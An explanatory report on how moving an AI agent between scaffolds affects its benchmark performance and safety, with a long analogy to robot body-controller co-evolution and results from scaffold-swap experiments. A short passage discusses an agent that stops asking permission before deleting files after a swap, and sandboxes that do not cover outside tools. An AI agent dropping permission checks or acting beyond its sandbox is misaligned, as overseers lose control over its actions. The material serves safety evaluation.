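# Changing an AI agent's scaffold and tools after training: effects on performance and safety

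## What is a scaffold, and what changes when it is swapped?

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act. The model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file, run a program or recall an earlier conversation, and it stops after one answer. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies instructions and a list of tools, carries out the actions the model writes down, returns the results as text and decides when the job is over. Many developers call this software a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) also records a narrower usage, in which the scaffold is the material the model works from (prompt, tool descriptions, output format) and the harness is the loop that runs the model. That distinction matters mainly inside training pipelines, so this report uses "scaffold"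 for both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for something different, the infrastructure that runs and grades tests.

A model can easily be moved from one scaffold to another. Some scaffolds are native, meaning a developer ships them for its own models, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and OpenAI with Codex. Others accept almost any model. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, point out that people choose a scaffold for its cost, licence, speed or handling of private data, not because a given model trained in it. The result is a scaffold swap, in which the same model weights run in different software with no further training. Whether a model that trained in one scaffold performs worse or behaves less safely in another depends on what the swap changes.

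### One coding task, step by step

Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a page of developer documentation, gives an example in which a programmer wants to fix a syntax error in a Python file, primes.py. The programmer's application sends the model the programmer's request for help and a list of tools, which contains only a text editor. The model replies that it will look at the file first and adds a structured call with the tool's name, the command "view" and the path primes.py.

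No file has been opened yet. The application parses the call, reads the file and returns its contents as text with numbered lines. The model now has the original request, its own call and the file as input. It writes another call, "str_replace", which gives the faulty text from line 19 (a for loop without its colon) and the corrected text. The application makes the replacement and returns one sentence confirming that the text matched at exactly one location. On the next pass, the model writes an explanation for the programmer without making another call, so the loop ends.

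The model ran three times and performed neither of the two actions. It only produced text that the application could parse, and some of the rules for that text are easy to miss. For example, the application returned the file with line numbers, but the text to replace must match the file exactly, including indentation, so the model has to leave out the numbers when it copies the line. If the text matches nothing or matches several places, the application returns an error and the model has to try again.

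Larger agents run the same loop for longer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex scaffold appends each tool call and its output to the prompt, then queries the model again, until the model replies with a plain message. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls. Each one lengthens the prompt, so the scaffold also has to keep the prompt within the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

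### The parts of a scaffold

*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into five parts and shows how to change each one without changing the task or the other four.

| Part | What it covers | A change to that part alone |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions on role and rules | Put the same rules inside a story with a character to play |
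| Tool interface | Tool names, parameters and call format | Replace descriptive names with opaque identifiers and add decoy tools that do nothing |
| Observations | The text that comes back after an action | Wrap the same output in metadata such as exit code, process ID and duration |
| Context management | How much history stays in view | Summarise older history and keep only the last five turns in full |
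| Workflow | The order of work that the scaffold imposes | Require a written plan before any action |

With three versions of each part, they get 3⁵ = 243 complete scaffolds for the same tasks. Outside the laboratory, the scaffolds people use differ in several parts at once. Thangarajah and colleagues compare four of these. OpenHands is the main open-source scaffold for collecting training data. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase. The fourth, mini-swe-agent, is about 100 lines of code and has no planning phase or tool-calling interface. The model can only write shell commands, so it would have to repair primes.py with something like a one-line search-and-replace. If a model's score drops after a move from Claude Code to mini-swe-agent, any of the five parts could be the cause.

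Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) divides scaffolds differently, sorting the source code of 13 coding agents along 12 dimensions in three layers: control, the interface to tools and environment, and resource management. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a similar study of eleven systems, objects that Rombaut's scheme leaves out permissions and the coordination of several agents. The five-part scheme has no separate place for permissions either, which is a drawback when studying safety. In Codex, permissions are set partly by a message in the prompt, which tells the agent which folders it may write to and when to ask the user before running a command, and partly by a sandbox that restricts what the shell tool can do. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from outside providers, which must enforce their own limits.

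### One action in two tool schemas

A tool schema fixes the names, parameters and format of a call. Anthropic's editor tool takes the repair to primes.py as an exact old string and a new one. The old string can be a fragment of line 19, as long as it occurs only once in the file:

```
command: str_replace
path:    primes.py
old_str: limit + 1)
new_str: limit + 1):
```

OpenAI's *Apply Patch* documents a tool for the same job that takes a diff, a notation in which a minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign a line to add. The same repair would look roughly like this:

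```
type: update_file
path: primes.py
diff: @@
      -    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
      +    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
```

Both calls produce the same file, but an application built for one could not parse the other. Developers don't supply a description of the format for either tool. Anthropic tells them that the schema is "built into Claude's model", and OpenAI tells them that the model already has what it needs to construct the operations. Neither company says how the format got into its model, but training is the obvious explanation.

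For a more controlled version, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, wrote three schemas for a simulated household. To walk to a drawer, the agent must write one of these, depending on the schema in force:

```
Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

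A tool call in the wrong format gets the reply "Invalid tool format", even if its meaning is clear. The last schema also merges 13 tools into five. The agent can do the same things in the house under all three schemas, so its action space (the set of actions available to it) stays the same while the wording changes. Removing the web search tool would change the action space, because some actions would then be impossible however the call was worded.

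### How a scaffold gets into the training data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded transcripts of agents at work. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which uses 30,395 transcripts, each one contains the system text, the user's task, the visible tool schemas, the agent's messages and calls, the tool outputs and the final answer. Training minimises the sum of −log π(token | everything before it), where π is the probability that the model assigns and a token is a word or a piece of one. The sum covers only tokens that the agent wrote, so the model sees tool outputs but is not trained to predict them. The model therefore learns what to write after the scaffold's text, and every call it imitates uses the tool names and argument format of the scaffold that recorded it. Developers often filter the transcripts too. Thangarajah and colleagues, for example, kept only the runs that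 correctly fixed the bug. They report that four well-known public collections (SWE-Gym, Nebius, SWE-Lego and CoderForge) all come from OpenHands. Such data contain nothing to distinguish habits that help only in OpenHands from good programming in general.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns reward. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, define an episode as one run on one task in one particular scaffold, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Their method compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. It then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in above-average attempts and lowers the probability of those from below-average ones. In a successful attempt, this reinforces tokens that merely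 got the call format right along with tokens that located the bug. When developers run RL through a finished scaffold, as *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes, the scaffold builds each prompt, executes the tools and controls the loop, while the training system receives only the calls to the model. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained this way in one fixed scaffold often learns "how to solve the task under that particular harness's interface conventions". It might come to depend on the order in which the scaffold lays out the history, or on the scaffold's cues for when to reflect and when to stop. The mechanism is plausible, but this is an engineering team's rationale for its own training recipe and doesn't show how large the effect is.

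### Expected success, and the tests that estimate it

Kim and colleagues write the goal of RL as J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the expected reward R over the episodes τ that a model with weights θ produces. They add that the scaffold shapes every state in those episodes. Adding the scaffold to the notation gives J(π, h), the expected success of policy π in scaffold h on a fixed set of tasks. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Hugging Face uses the word broadly, for behaviour that depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Here π means the trained model alone, so h can change while π stays fixed. Training in scaffold A searches for weights that raise J(π, A). That objective does not include J(π, B), so success in scaffold B is a by-product and may be high or low.

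Researchers estimate J by running benchmarks, a few of which recur. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-checked GitHub issues, which are reports of real faults in popular Python projects. The agent edits the code and passes only if its edits fix the failing tests without breaking others. Terminal-Bench gives the agent technical jobs to complete from start to finish at a command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. ALFWorld, the simulated household from the drawer example, is entirely text-based and has 3,827 tasks of six types, such as putting a plate on the coffee table or cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. Because its world is small, researchers can rewrite its tools and rerun training with modest resources, but its results are also less informative about professional work.

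The usual score is pass@1, the fraction of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt. Le and colleagues make several attempts per task and average the results, which estimates the same quantity with less noise. Pass@k instead counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k.

In principle, a swap experiment is easy to run. NVIDIA's *Compare Harnesses*, a guide for users of its testing software, advises varying only the scaffold and keeping the model, the tasks and the number of repeats fixed. It also warns that a grading program written for a particular scaffold's behaviour can return wrong scores, without any error message, when used with an unsupported scaffold. Some apparent drops in J may be grading errors of this kind.

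### Three questions about a swap

People ask three different questions about a scaffold swap and often confuse them. One is whether scaffold A is better than scaffold B for every model π, so that J(π, A) exceeds J(π, B). For example, a scaffold that cuts off long error messages will probably hurt any model that needs to read them. The scaffold's design would cause that harm even if no model had ever trained in either scaffold.

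Another is whether training has fitted a model to its own scaffold. Engineers face a similar problem with robots when they change a body and keep the controller that they developed with it. A drop from A to B cannot settle the matter, because B may be worse for everyone. It takes a comparison model, ideally the same one before training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained in A solves 50% of tasks in A and 30% in B, while before training it solved 25% in A and 20% in B. The trained model loses 20 percentage points in the swap and the untrained one loses 5. The remaining 15 are the mismatch loss, the part of the drop that belongs to the pairing:

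[J(π, A) − J(π, B)] − [J(π₀, A) − J(π₀, B)]

where π₀ is the untrained model. The subtraction is rough, since a model that starts at 25% has less to lose. In this example the trained model also loses the larger share of its own score, 40% against 20%, which makes the case for fit stronger.

The same idea can be applied statistically across many models and scaffolds. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into a model effect, a scaffold effect, their interaction and variation between repeated runs. The interaction captures whether a scaffold suits some models better than others. The paper's main measure, "harness share", adds the scaffold effect and the interaction, so it can be large even when the interaction is zero. Even a clear interaction doesn't show what caused it. For example, a model with a short context window may do badly in a scaffold that keeps the full history,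 whatever the model was trained on.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the model and the scaffold jointly produce every agent score. To compare models fairly, it proposes either using a single locked scaffold for all models or testing each model in the same set of several scaffolds. Locking the scaffold removes one source of confusion, but a model trained in that scaffold has an advantage that will look like general ability in the ranking, and only the second design can reveal it.

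The remaining question is whether the model refuses a harmful request, asks before a risky step or checks its work, and whether these dispositions persist after the swap. Success rates don't measure them, since an agent may solve just as many tasks while asking permission less often. Researchers have to replace R with a different outcome. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses 60,112 outcomes, each scored safe or unsafe, across several models, scaffolds and benchmarks.

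A change in behaviour can also have more than one source. If a model asks before deleting files in Codex but stops asking in another scaffold, the new scaffold may lack the instruction about when to ask, and the remedy is to restore it. Or the instruction may be there in different words, and the habit the model learned in training may depend on the original wording. In that case the remedy is probably more training. A sandbox can also block a dangerous command whatever the model's disposition, so a swap that removes the sandbox makes the agent more dangerous even if the model writes exactly the same text.

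## What happens when a robot's body changes under its controller?

In robotics, an agent consists of a body and a controller, the program that drives the body's muscles or motors. Researchers can generate thousands of bodies in a simulator, pair them with different controllers and measure how well each pair moves. This makes it easy to see how two parts become fitted to each other, though language models may not behave the same way. A controller that developed with one body usually does badly when that body changes, even if the new body is better. Controllers trained on many bodies perform far better with a new one.

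### Evolving a body and a controller together

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random creatures and scores each one in the simulator, usually on how far it travels. It keeps the best, copies them with small random changes (mutations) and discards the worst. Each round is a generation, and a run may last thousands of them.

In *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2016) built soft virtual creatures from small cubes called voxels, in a 7 × 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 343 positions can be empty, passive tissue or muscle, so there are 3³⁴³ (about 4.5 × 10¹⁶³) possible bodies. The muscles swell and shrink in a steady rhythm. The controller, which has no sensors, sets the speed of that rhythm and how far each muscle runs ahead of or behind a shared clock.

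Two small networks encode each creature. One uses a voxel's coordinates to determine what fills that position, and the other uses them to determine the muscle's timing. Each mutation alters only one network, chosen with equal probability, so it is always clear whether an improvement came from a new body or a new controller. A creature's score is the distance it travels in 20 beats. Cheney and colleagues ran the process 30 times, for 5,000 generations each.

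Most bodies reached their final overall shape within the first 100 generations. The shapes differed from run to run, which suggests that many runs settled on a shape that wasn't the best possible. On average, the final body appeared at generation 558, while the mutation that produced the best controller came at generation 2,926.

In another test with similar results, the experimenters froze the bodies at a chosen generation and let only the controllers keep evolving. Freezing the bodies at generation 25 or later made no statistically significant difference to the creatures' final distance, so almost 5,000 further generations of body mutations had added little. Freezing the controllers instead reduced the distance by a statistically significant amount when done at generation 100 or earlier, but not at generation 250 or later. With 30 runs and one p-value as low as 0.06, the test could have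 missed a small benefit from later body changes.

Final bodies still appeared much earlier than final controllers, at generation 419 versus 2,968, when Cheney and colleagues added a reward for using few muscles. They added the reward, which produced more elaborate shapes, to test whether the gap arose because body shape hardly matters on flat ground, where almost any soft body can move.

Another check did not support their claim. When they allowed each muscle only two possible timings, the last improvements came at generation 665 for bodies and 795 for controllers, which is not a significant difference. They reply that choosing between two kinds of muscle is part of designing the body, so this version had almost no control left to optimise. That's a fair point, but the result also fits a simpler explanation. Continuous timings allow endless fine-tuning, so controllers might keep improving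 for longer even if nothing were holding the bodies back.

### Why a better body scores worse

Cheney and colleagues offer a different explanation. A controller acts on the world only through the body, so changing the body alters the effect of every command, which they describe as "scrambling" the controller. Changing the controller is less disruptive because the body still responds to each command as it did before.

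A follow-up paper, *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017), illustrates the problem with a four-legged robot. Its controller has evolved to contract a muscle near the hip just hard enough to swing a leg forward and land it in front of the body. Then a mutation makes the legs longer. Longer strides should make the robot faster, but longer legs are much harder to swing. If a uniform leg becomes 1.5 times as long and stays equally thick, its moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) rises by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. The same push then gives the leg less than a third of the angular acceleration, and the robot stumbles.

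Some invented numbers show what the search does with such a robot. Let J(π, b) be the distance in voxels that controller π covers in body b, with two bodies and two controllers:

| | Gentle push | Strong push |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 20 | 14 |
| Long legs | 12 | 30 |

The search starts with a robot that has short legs and a gentle push, and its score is the 20 voxels it covers. A mutation that lengthens the legs lowers the score to 12, so the algorithm discards the new robot. A mutation that strengthens the push makes the short legs overshoot, which lowers the score to 14, so the algorithm discards that robot too. A robot with both changes would cover 30 voxels, but the algorithm tries one mutation at a time, and each change alone lowers the score.

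Suppose the long-legged robot's controller could gain one voxel every ten generations. The robot would match its parent's 20 voxels after 80 generations and reach 30 after 180. But ordinary selection compares the two immediately, while the new robot is still at 12, so it rejects a better body because the controller has not yet adapted to it. Once selection has rejected every neighbouring body in this way, the body stops changing.

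### Giving a new body time to recover

If this explanation is right, a search that waits for controllers to readapt should find better robots. Cheney and colleagues tested this in the 2017 paper with a method they call morphological innovation protection. It adds three rules to the algorithm:

1. Every robot has an age, which is the number of generations since its body last changed.
2. A mutation to the body resets the age to zero, while a mutation to the controller leaves it running.
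3. A robot drops out only if another robot travels farther and is no older.

In the example, the long-legged robot starts at age 0 and covers 12 voxels. Its parent covers 20 but has had the same body for, say, 300 generations, so it cannot displace the newcomer. A different robot with an equally new body could displace it by covering 15. If the long-legged robot passes 20 while its parent stays at 20, the parent drops out because it is both older and slower. Cheney and colleagues call this an overtake. Researchers don't have to set the length of the new body's protection in advance.

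They tested the method on robots of up to 5 × 5 × 5 voxels, with 30 runs per condition, each evolving a population of 50 for 5,000 generations. The best robots travelled 32.0 voxels on average when new bodies were protected, compared with 21.7 without protection. The difference grew between generations 1,000 and 5,000, when the protected robots gained 6.0 voxels and the unprotected ones gained 0.7, which was not a significant increase.

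Protection also keeps the population more varied, and that alone might have helped. A third condition tested this by resetting the age when the controller changed, which gave the body time to adapt to the new controller. These robots covered only 22.0 voxels, not significantly farther than robots with no protection. The benefit therefore depended on whether the controller or the body got the extra time to adapt.

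With bodies protected, new bodies that started out behind their parents later overtook them 76.7 times per run, compared with 1.4 times without protection. With controllers protected, new controllers overtook their parents almost as often, 74.5 times per run, yet the robots ended up no faster. Ordinary selection was discarding good bodies, but it was probably already finding good controllers, so protecting the weak ones added little.

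The results also count against the more mundane explanation from 2016. Fine-tuning may well have kept the controllers improving for longer, but the bodies also had plenty of room to improve, and the ordinary search didn't find those improvements. A shortage of new bodies to try doesn't explain the stagnation either. In preliminary runs without protection, Cheney and colleagues varied the ratio of body to controller mutations from 1:99 to 99:1, and none of the ratios fixed it.

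The journal version, *Scalable co-optimization of morphology and control in embodied machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2018), also covers larger robots of up to 10 × 10 × 10 voxels. In a robot that size, a mutation may alter a few voxels out of a thousand and make no practical difference, but it would still reset the age. The researchers therefore counted a body as new only if more than 20% of its voxels changed. A harder version of the task replaced the rhythmic muscles with neural-network controllers that respond to feedback.

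| Average distance in voxels | No protection | Controllers protected | Bodies protected | Bodies protected, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small robots | 21.7 | 22.0 | 32.0 | no added benefit |
| Large robots | 32.6 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 60.7 |
| Neural-network controllers | 13.9 | 15.4 | 17.2 | 31.3 |

With the threshold, the ten best runs on large robots started from different bodies but all ended with the same one, which is consistent with the search no longer getting stuck near its starting point. The size of the gain is less certain. Cheney and colleagues chose 20% after trying seven values, which inflates the result somewhat, and for the large robots the difference between 43.3 and 60.7 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). With neural-network controllers, protection without the threshold added only about three voxels. All of these robots were soft, and a rigid robot that gained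 or lost a limb might need a differently structured controller, which waiting longer would not provide.

### Better bodies that the search had missed

The results with protection are indirect evidence that the search was discarding good bodies. Mertan and Cheney (2024), in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, looked for specific bodies that a joint search had failed to find. They simulated two-dimensional soft robots in Evolution Gym and compared two kinds of controller. One was a small neural network that sensed the voxels around each muscle and evolved along with the body. The other was fixed and made every muscle expand and contract in turn. With a fixed controller, only the body can evolve, so body and controller cannot become fitted to each other in a way that blocks the search.

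Mertan and Cheney tested two sizes of robot, each on flat ground and on an unsteady bridge. They ran each combination ten times for 10,000 generations. The crude fixed controller performed best in all four settings, although the neural network should have been able to learn the same simple rhythm.

The researchers then took the bodies that had evolved with the fixed controller and trained new neural-network controllers on them from scratch. In three of the four settings, these robots outperformed the ones whose bodies and neural networks had evolved together. The joint search had therefore missed better bodies for neural-network control.

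To check whether any fresh round of training would have helped, Mertan and Cheney retrained controllers from scratch on the bodies from the joint search. Scores did not change significantly in any setting, so the old controllers were already about as good as their bodies allowed. They then put the fixed controller into those same bodies. It did very badly, and most of the robots could not reach the end of the course. The fixed controller had done better earlier because the search could find bodies that suited it, not because it was better in general.

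Mertan and Cheney compare the process to a first-mover advantage in business. When a body appears early, its controller has thousands of generations to improve. A later rival may have more potential, but it has to compete before its controller has adapted to it. The fixed controller removes this advantage because each body then has only one possible score. Ten runs per setting is a small sample and walking is a simple task, but the result of the retraining test is hard to explain any other way.

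### A map of 1.3 million bodies

Measuring how often a search discards a better body requires knowing how good every body could be. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, made this feasible by shrinking the robots to a 3 × 3 grid, which still leaves 1,305,840 workable bodies. They evolved a controller for each body over 300 generations and recorded the best score as an estimate of that body's potential.

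The estimates are rough, especially for the best bodies. Their ranking was still changing when training stopped, and their ranking early in training bore almost no relation to the final one. Controllers take longer to learn to use some good bodies, so an algorithm that has to choose between good bodies early on is close to guessing.

Mertan and Cheney then ran three algorithms on the joint problem, 100 times each for 10,000 generations. The first favours robots that reach a given score in fewer generations and adds a random new robot each generation. The second, MAP-Elites, keeps the best robot for each combination of active and passive voxels. The third was morphological innovation protection. They counted a body as near-optimal if its score was in the top 30% of the range of scores, a generous standard that 308 bodies met. The algorithms found a near-optimal body in 17, 22 and 13 of their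 100 runs, respectively.

Many runs stopped before reaching even a local peak, meaning a body that no single-voxel change could improve. This happened in 78, 38 and 57 runs in 100 for the three algorithms. The map also shows that when a mutation changed the body, the robot's score fell by more than the difference in potential between the old and new bodies. This extra drop came from putting a controller into a body it had not developed with. Because of it, all three algorithms regularly eliminated bodies with more potential than the ones they kept, and so stopped too soon.

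For comparison, Mertan and Cheney had an algorithm search over bodies alone, using the scores from the map. It consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. This shows that the bodies were easy to search, and that the difficulty came from judging them through controllers that were still adapting. The method isn't a practical remedy, because the map had required a separate training run for every body.

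The 2017 diagnosis has held up better than its remedy, innovation protection, which did slightly worse here than the other two methods, although it also found the single best robot. Mertan and Cheney suggest this may be because there was no threshold, so every one-voxel change earned protection. But protection had helped the small robots of 2017 without any threshold. The methods it was compared with may matter more. The 2017 study compared it with plain selection on distance, whereas both of the other methods here have their own ways of keeping weaker robots alive.

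### When changing bodies helps the controller

Another result in the same study points the other way. For each of the five best bodies on the map, the best known controller had come from a joint search with innovation protection, so it had developed through a succession of different bodies. Mertan and Cheney then trained controllers from scratch on each final body, with ten attempts per body and about as much computation as the joint search had spent on controllers. For two of the five bodies, they estimate a less than 1% chance that training from scratch would match the controller from the joint search.

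Their explanation is that training on one body can get stuck when the controller finds a passable gait that any small change would make worse. If the body changes during training, a different gait may become the best one, and when the body changes again, the controller starts from a gait it would never have reached directly. If this is right, the common practice of designing a robot first and training its controller afterwards may produce worse controllers than the hardware allows.

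The evidence for this is thin, as Mertan and Cheney acknowledge. They found these five cases among 300 joint runs, each using twice the computation of a single retraining run, so they were comparing exceptional successes with ordinary attempts. In their 2024 experiment, retraining from scratch did just as well as the joint search.

In *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, Bongard (2011) ran a better-controlled test by fixing the sequence of bodies in advance. Simulated robots had to travel to a light 20 metres away. In the first phase, each robot began as a legless, eel-like body and grew legs while it moved, standing upright only at the end of its trial. Once a controller succeeded, it moved to the next phase. The legs finished growing two-thirds of the way through the trial in the second phase and one-third of the way through in the third. In the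 last phase, the robot had legs from the start. Bongard compared this schedule with four others in 5,000 runs, using a four-legged and a six-legged robot and placing the light in five positions.

Robots that grew during their trials learned the final task faster than robots that had legs throughout. The difference was significant in all five light positions for the six-legged robot and in the hardest one for the four-legged robot. Bongard then reran each final controller 100 times while small random forces disturbed the robot. Controllers that had previously controlled growing bodies lost less of their performance.

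One of the comparison schedules used legless bodies at first and legged ones at the end, but never changed a body during a trial. Performance fell sharply at each abrupt change between phases, and the robots took longer to learn the task than robots whose bodies never changed. When bodies grew during the trial, a successful controller had already driven every intermediate shape, including the upright one, so less was new in the next phase. Bongard checked this with other growth schedules and found that one that kept the adult form out of the first phase lost the advantage.

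Bongard thinks these controllers were more robust because they had to work across a wider range of relations between movement and sensation. That is plausible, but Bongard also observed that they relied more on the spine and less on the legs, a pattern carried over from the legless stage. This gait may itself be steadier, and if so, the variety of bodies helped only by leading the search to it.

Some ways of moving tolerate a change of body better than others. In Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard's *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2018), robots that trotted had a tightly coupled body and controller, and a mutation to one tended to disrupt the other. Robots that rolled had bodies that worked with many patterns of muscle activity, so evolution could change either the body or the controller without disrupting the other. How much a change of body disrupts a behaviour therefore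 depends partly on how much the behaviour relies on precise timing.

Some bodies may also let a controller relearn more than others. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023) measures this as a robot's score after learning minus its score before. In one experiment, offspring inherited their parents' controllers but received random bodies. The gain from learning still grew over the generations, though less steeply than in robots whose bodies had evolved.

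### One policy for many bodies

Bongard's controllers ended up in a body they had already trained in. Zero-shot transfer is a harder test, in which robotics researchers put a controller into a body that was absent from training and allow it no further learning. They usually train one policy on many bodies at once and give it a description of the body it controls, such as the position and range of each joint. The controllers in the evolution experiments received no such description.

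Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, tested how well a walking policy trained on many robot bodies controls bodies it wasn't trained on. They generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, which varied in size, limb length, number of knees and joint range. They held out about a fifth of the robots for testing and used RL to train a separate expert for each of the others. They then trained a single policy to imitate all the experts.

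As the number of training bodies rose from about 40 to 817 (5% to 100% of the set), the average reward on unseen robots rose from 18 to nearly 30. The reward combines several aspects of walking, and its scale differs between types of robot, so the increase can't be read as a change in success rate. For four- and six-legged robots, the benefit levelled off at around 100 training bodies. Two-legged robots, which fall over more easily, were still improving when all the training bodies were used.

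Training on more bodies also means training on more data, which alone could explain the gain. Ai and colleagues therefore kept the number of bodies at 5% of the full set and collected more and more recordings from them. Performance soon stopped rising, well below that of policies trained on the full set, which is good evidence that variety itself matters. The type of body also mattered. Policies trained on only one type earned between a fifth and a half of the best policy's reward on the mixed test.

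The policy also controlled two real robots that were not in the training set, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a two-legged Unitree H1, with no further training. When the researchers restricted the movement of one of the Go2's knees, it walked with a stable limp. Transfer to the H1 was noticeably worse. The policy was trained only on flat ground, and mass distribution and motor type did not vary within each type of robot, so changing either would test the policy on a kind of variation it had not seen in training.

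Smaller studies also find that success rises with more training bodies, but they differ on how many are enough. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), policies learned to make humanoid robots stand up after a fall. Success on an unseen robot called Wolfgang rose from 37% with one training body to 86% with four, then levelled off and dipped slightly with six. Wolfgang was the easiest robot to transfer to, so 86% is a favourable case. Adding a robot to the training set helped only when the set covered the range of sizes and proportions without large gaps.

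*Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) compares two network designs trained on sets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 robots. Results on unseen bodies improved with more training robots, but on sloping ground one design gained considerably more from each addition than the other. The number of bodies a policy needs to generalize probably depends on the task, the network and how much the new body differs from those in training.

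The largest test so far is *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which generated about 800,000 simulated robot arms that differ in joints, lengths, weight and stiffness, and recorded successful attempts at picking up objects, placing them, and opening and closing things. Its policy receives camera images, an instruction and a description of where each joint is in the camera's view. It succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 test episodes, all with a new arm and a new scene.

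Halving the number of training arms lowered success by 6.5 percentage points, and cutting it to an eighth lowered success by 26.8. Each doubling between 100,000 and 400,000 arms therefore added about ten points on average, and the last doubling, from 400,000 to the full set, added less. Unlike Ai and colleagues' experiment, this one can't separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data, because each arm contributed only one or two recordings.

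Four existing policies, each in a version specialised for one kind of arm, succeeded on 4.4% to 17.8% of the same episodes. It is tempting to read the whole gap as the price of specialisation, but these policies were not strong in the simulator to begin with. The best of them, π0.5, managed only 28.2% on a separate test with its own arm, the Franka Panda. The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

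| Success rate | Franka arm | Unseen arms |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, picking up | 29.5% | 1.9% |
| OmniAct, picking up | 89.2% | 70.4% |
| π0.5, closing | 73.4% | 69.2% |
| OmniAct, closing | 52.8% | 71.8% |

OmniAct had not trained on the Franka either, so it can serve as a comparison, though a rough one, because it trained in this simulator on arms from the same generator as the test arms. Its success at picking things up fell by about a fifth between the two tests, which suggests that the unseen arms, or their scenes, are somewhat harder in general. π0.5's success at picking things up fell by 94%, but its success at closing things hardly fell at all. A grasp requires bringing the fingers to an exact place at an exact angle, while pushing a door or drawer allows more error, so it makes sense that a new arm harms grasping much more.

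Fan and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, control the unseen arms on three of the six kinds of task. It succeeded in 41.1% of episodes, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct on the same tasks with the same step limit. With twice as many steps, it reached 54.8%, largely by noticing when an attempt had failed and trying a different approach. This ability seems to make up for part of the missing practice.

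Giving the policy a description of the robot's body helps beyond training it on varied bodies. Removing the description from OmniAct lowered its score by only 5.1 points in simulation, where the policy can work out much of the arm's shape from the images. The difference was much larger on a real OpenYAM arm, which is smaller and lighter than nearly all the training arms and had a gripper absent from training. OmniAct completed 13 of 20 trials there, while a rival design with the same training data but no description completed none. The rival had completed 11 of 20 on a real Franka, an arm much closer to the middle of the training range. Fan and colleagues conclude that varied training is enough for bodies similar to those in training, and that the description lets the policy control a body at the edge of the range. This evidence is promising, but 20 trials on one such arm are too few to establish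 a general rule.

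## Does a model trained in one scaffold do worse in another?

The most direct test is to train two copies of a model, each in a different scaffold, and run each copy in both scaffolds. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenHands and the much simpler mini-swe-agent. Each copy lost roughly half to two-thirds of its score in the scaffold it had not trained in. Other models lose much less when they switch scaffolds, and some lose nothing.

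### One model, two training scaffolds

Peng and colleagues had MiniMax-M2.5 work on real GitHub issues in both scaffolds, and took 12,000 transcripts of successful fixes from each. They then used SFT with the same settings to train two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a weaker open model with 30 billion parameters, one on each set of transcripts. They tested both copies on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training scaffold | Solved in mini-swe-agent | Solved in OpenHands |
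|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the Qwen model solved 22.0% of the tasks in OpenHands. Training on OpenHands transcripts raised that by 31.5 percentage points. The model trained on mini-swe-agent transcripts solved more than half of the tasks in mini-swe-agent, but in OpenHands it solved 19.0%, no better than before training. With 500 tasks, the drop from 22.0% could be chance.

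With two trained versions, each can serve as the comparison for the other. Let A be mini-swe-agent and B be OpenHands, and let π_A and π_B be the versions trained in them. The mismatch loss is half the difference between the matched scores and the mismatched ones:

½ {[J(π_A, A) + J(π_B, B)] − [J(π_A, B) + J(π_B, A)]}

= ½ {(57.9 + 53.5) − (19.0 + 28.0)}

= ½ (111.4 − 47.0) = 32.2 points

Each scaffold appears once in each sum, and so does each version of the model. If one scaffold is easier for both versions, or one collection of transcripts is better, the advantage cancels out. The remainder counts the mismatch twice, once for each version, so the formula halves it. Chance could move the result by about four points in either direction, which is small compared with 32.2. But Peng and colleagues report only one score per pairing, so it's unclear how much the result would change if the training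 were repeated.

The version trained in mini-swe-agent lost 38.9 points when it moved to OpenHands, and the version trained in OpenHands lost 25.5 when it moved to mini-swe-agent. Averaging the two drops gives 32.2 points as the effect of training in a different scaffold. The two versions scored 6.7 points higher on average in mini-swe-agent, which made the first drop 6.7 points larger than the training effect and the second 6.7 points smaller. The first test alone would therefore have overstated the training effect by 6.7 points.

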